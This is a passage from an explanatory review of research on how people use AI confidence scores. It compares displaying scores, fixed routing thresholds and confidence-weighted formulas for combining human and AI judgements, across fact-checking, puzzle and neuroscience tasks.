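Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI's output could help people with the sentences that routing would give them. They used ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts or arrangements of the output.

The table shows four of the groups. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression.

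| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and labels | 86% | about 43% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus reasoning, labels and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |

Overall accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the evidence without the AI's conclusions. The evidence alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and its labels ("accurate" or "inaccurate") helped more when the AI was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong, a drop that Jain and colleagues call over-reliance.

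The study does not show that the confidence score itself caused over-reliance, although its abstract attributes over-reliance to displaying explanations, confidence and labels. No group saw the score without the AI's label. Two pairs of groups differed only in whether they saw the score, and neither pair shows a clear effect. In the pair in the last two rows of the table, people who saw the score seem to have followed the AI slightly less, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error. In the other pair, one group saw only the label and the other also saw the score. The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong was significant with the score (p = .042) and not quite significant without it, which is not good evidence that the two groups differed.

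These groups were also a poor test of how much a score can help. Routing had already used most of the information in the score, and every sentence in the table scored between 50% and 62%, so people could learn little from the display about which of the AI's verdicts to doubt.

### How the benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence, to measure how evidence affected the combined result. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when people had no help.

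But some of the extra two points could have come from practice rather than the evidence. The new round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round.

A later round supports this suspicion. By then, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared. The full output with confidence now lowered individual accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004), while the full output without confidence had no significant effect. The combined accuracies of these two conditions were again close, at 88.9% and 89.3%.

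People in this later round rated all 1,918 sentences, so we can compare displaying the score with routing by it. Those who saw the AI's output did better than those without help, but they didn't beat the AI. Routing, which used the same score to decide which sentences people should judge, did beat the AI. The score therefore contained useful information that people didn't fully use when they saw it, although they saw it alongside a lot of other material.

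### A rule applied to people who had seen the scores

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides a closer comparison because its rule reuses the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities. These 20 people solved visual puzzles with a probability shown beside each of eight options, and they did about as well as the AI alone.

The rule in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* was to take the AI's answer if its top option led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise to keep the person's answer. The researchers set this threshold before looking at how well people had done. The rule was right 69.5% of the time.

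| | People who saw the probabilities | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's answer when it was right | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

Because the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, the difference is

$$0.6 \times (95.0 - 75.8) + 0.4 \times (31.2 - 37.5) = 11.5 - 2.5 = 9.0$$

percentage points. The people caught slightly more of the AI's errors than the rule did, but they rejected far more of its correct answers. Many of their rejections came when the AI's top option was well ahead.

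The test had only ten puzzles, so each one counts for ten percentage points of the AI's accuracy, and another ten could give quite a different result. The researchers treat it as a benchmark and didn't test whether the difference was significant.

Seeing the probabilities didn't improve accuracy on the law-school questions in the same project, but this looks more like a case where the score contained little useful information. The language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the scores would help little whether a person or a fixed threshold used them.

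How much accuracy a better rule could recover also depends on the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* simulated a decision rule with well-calibrated trust. The rule recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with the stronger of two language models and almost nothing with the weaker one.

### How people weigh a score against their own confidence

When people disagree with an AI, they have to compare its confidence with their own. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. Their 89 participants watched moving dots, drew a line to show the main direction of movement and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's line and confidence, drew a final line and learned the true direction. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction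 counted as correct.

The researchers measured the adviser's influence by how far people moved towards its line:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{shift from first to final answer}}{\text{distance between the person's and the adviser's answers}}$$

Influence is 0 if people ignore the adviser and 1 if they adopt its answer completely. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so participants should have given both opinions equal weight, for an average influence of about 0.5, but the actual average was 0.36.

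Zonca and colleagues also built a statistical model that made the best use of everything a participant had seen so far. It serves the same purpose as a fixed rule but is more elaborate and keeps learning. In one experiment, people had to learn what each adviser was like from feedback. In another, the researchers also told participants beforehand how accurate and confident they and the adviser were, and how well each one's confidence predicted accuracy.

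| Adviser | Shortfall from the model, feedback only | Shortfall when also told about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate than the person | 12 points | 10 points |
| Confidence strongly related to accuracy | 8 points | 6 points |
| Same accuracy and confidence pattern as the person | 4 points | 4 points |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 points | no significant shortfall |

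People did as well as they could have when the adviser's confidence was uninformative, since it gave them nothing to use. When the confidence was informative, they fell well short of what they could have achieved, even though that adviser was no more accurate. They improved by 11 points with its advice in the first experiment, but according to the model, they could have improved by about 19.

One reason is that people gave the adviser's confidence too little weight. Compared with the model, they underused it more than seven times as much as they underused their own confidence. They were also too easily swayed by an adviser that always sounded surer, even when it was no more accurate.

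People who knew the adviser's abilities in advance came no closer to the model's weighting overall (p = .47), so ignorance of those abilities can't be the main reason people depart from it. Those who knew them did respond somewhat better when the adviser was more confident than they were. The people whose own confidence best predicted their accuracy also made better use of advice.

Participants saw the adviser's confidence on every trial, so the study measures how people use a score but not whether displaying one helps. The advisers were simulated. The model had no limits on memory or effort, so even a person trying their best would find it hard to match.

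People also rely on their own confidence when they have no score from the AI. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the 27 participants knew only that the AI's past accuracy was about 76% and saw no score for individual puzzles. In 206 disagreements with the AI, people adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident.

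These participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. The percentages in the appendix imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%, so following it every time would have been only slightly more accurate. Much of the gap between 49.8% and 76% may therefore come from which puzzles the results cover, and none of it is evidence that people misused a score.

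### Can people learn to judge their own confidence?

Papantonis and Belle found that people benefited from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. This is how a score should work, but it depends on people being unsure when they are likely to be wrong, because someone who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to defer to the model.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with the income task. In the first experiment, 50 people saw the AI's prediction with its confidence score and 44 saw only the prediction. As in the original income experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the score made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right, probably because seeing the score reminded them that the AI was uncertain. People whose confidence was a poor guide to their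 own accuracy made more mistakes of both kinds.

Ma and colleagues then tried three ways to improve people's judgement of their own accuracy. Asking people why their answer might be wrong improved their judgement, but they found it tiring. Feedback on past overconfidence and underconfidence also worked. Letting people bet coins on their answers did not clearly help. In a final experiment, where everyone saw the AI's score, people who had been helped to calibrate their confidence made more accurate decisions than those who hadn't. They rejected good advice less often, though they accepted bad advice just as often.

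That result suggests that some of the information in a score goes unused because people don't know how good their own answers are. But practice with feedback can also teach people about the task, which may explain part of the result. A later paper, *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), estimates that adjusting people's confidence could improve performance by up to around 50%, but this figure comes from a scenario analysis that assumes the adjustment works.

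Human-AI teams can sometimes outperform their AIs without a fixed rule. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with about three-quarters for the best choice among the team's AIs and just over a third for unaided people. The teams' final answers differed from both AI answers 7.7% of the time, so a few well-chosen corrections may be enough to produce the gain. The result doesn't separate the effect of a confidence score from the rest of the collaboration.

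### Weighting each judgement by its confidence

Routing uses only one answer per case and ignores how sure the person is. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined both answers instead. For a choice between two options, their formula for the probability that the first is correct is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

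Here $x_H$ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. $x_M$ is the machine's confidence, signed the same way. The weights $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ are estimated from past cases with known answers, and the constant $\beta_0$ allows for one option being correct more often.

Suppose $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_H = 1$ and $\beta_M = 2$, and the person chooses the first option with confidence 0.8. If the machine chooses the second with confidence 0.3, the sum is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so the rule picks the person's answer. If the machine's confidence is 0.9 instead, the sum is $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$, so the rule picks the machine's answer.

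Without confidence, every $x$ is either 1 or −1. The machine has the larger weight, so the combined answer always matches the machine's and is exactly as accurate. In a simple pair like this one, the combination can beat its better member only by using confidence.

Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on a task where neuroscientists and language models had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The test used 100 pairs of summaries and 503 judgements from 171 neuroscientists. The three language models, all from the Llama 2 family released in 2023, were slightly more accurate than the people. Adding a person improved every team of one or more models, and a person and a model together did better than two models.

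When the researchers removed confidence from the formula, accuracy fell and teams with a person no longer did reliably better than teams of models alone (p = .36). The people and the models were both more accurate when more confident and tended to make mistakes on different cases, and a fixed formula was able to use both facts.

Confidence made no difference to the formula's results on the noisy images that Steyvers and colleagues had used earlier. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the image classifiers giving high scores to most of their answers. But Steyvers and colleagues' more elaborate formula did benefit from the classifiers' confidence on those images, so a score that doesn't improve one rule's results may still be useful.

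The people in both tasks gave their answers and confidence without seeing the machine's. A formula might help less if people had already seen a score. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people partly adopt the AI's confidence as their own when they make a final decision, so their stated confidence would add less independent information.

### Labelled data and stable behaviour

A fixed rule needs past cases with known answers, and it relies on people and models continuing to behave as they did in those cases. It may need many of these cases. If Jain and colleagues had labelled only 200 sentences, about 29 would have fallen below their threshold. The standard error of the difference between people and the AI on those 29 would have been about 12 points, larger than the 10.8-point difference itself. With all 280 sentences below the threshold, the standard error was about 4 points.

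However, displaying a score requires much of the same data. Developers need known answers to check that the score is calibrated, and people need feedback to learn what it means for their own decisions. Developers can fit a rule to everyone's cases at once, while each person learns mainly from their own. The rules are also simple, since routing has one threshold to set and the formula for a person and a machine has three numbers. Yáñez and colleagues tested their formula on each pair of summaries after fitting it to the other 99, so overfitting doesn't explain its success. More complex rules need more data, though Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that the best policy is easier to learn when the person's and the AI's confidence are aligned.

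Stable behaviour is harder to guarantee. The fact-checkers became considerably more accurate with practice, but the best threshold barely changed and never went above 75%, so a rule fitted to them as beginners would still have worked after they had practised. A new model or a different kind of sentence could easily require a new threshold. Jain and colleagues also expect reliable labels to become harder to obtain as AI catches up with the experts who provide them.

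Yáñez and colleagues add that a person may contribute little to a far more accurate machine. They deliberately chose models that were only slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, although stronger ones already existed.

Routing also takes most decisions away from people, which may be unacceptable where a person must remain responsible. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that people could still make the final decisions and use the probabilities to see which cases to check more closely. But this would again depend on people using the score well, and neither arrangement catches errors that the AI makes confidently. In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 were on sentences above the threshold, which routing would not have sent to a person.
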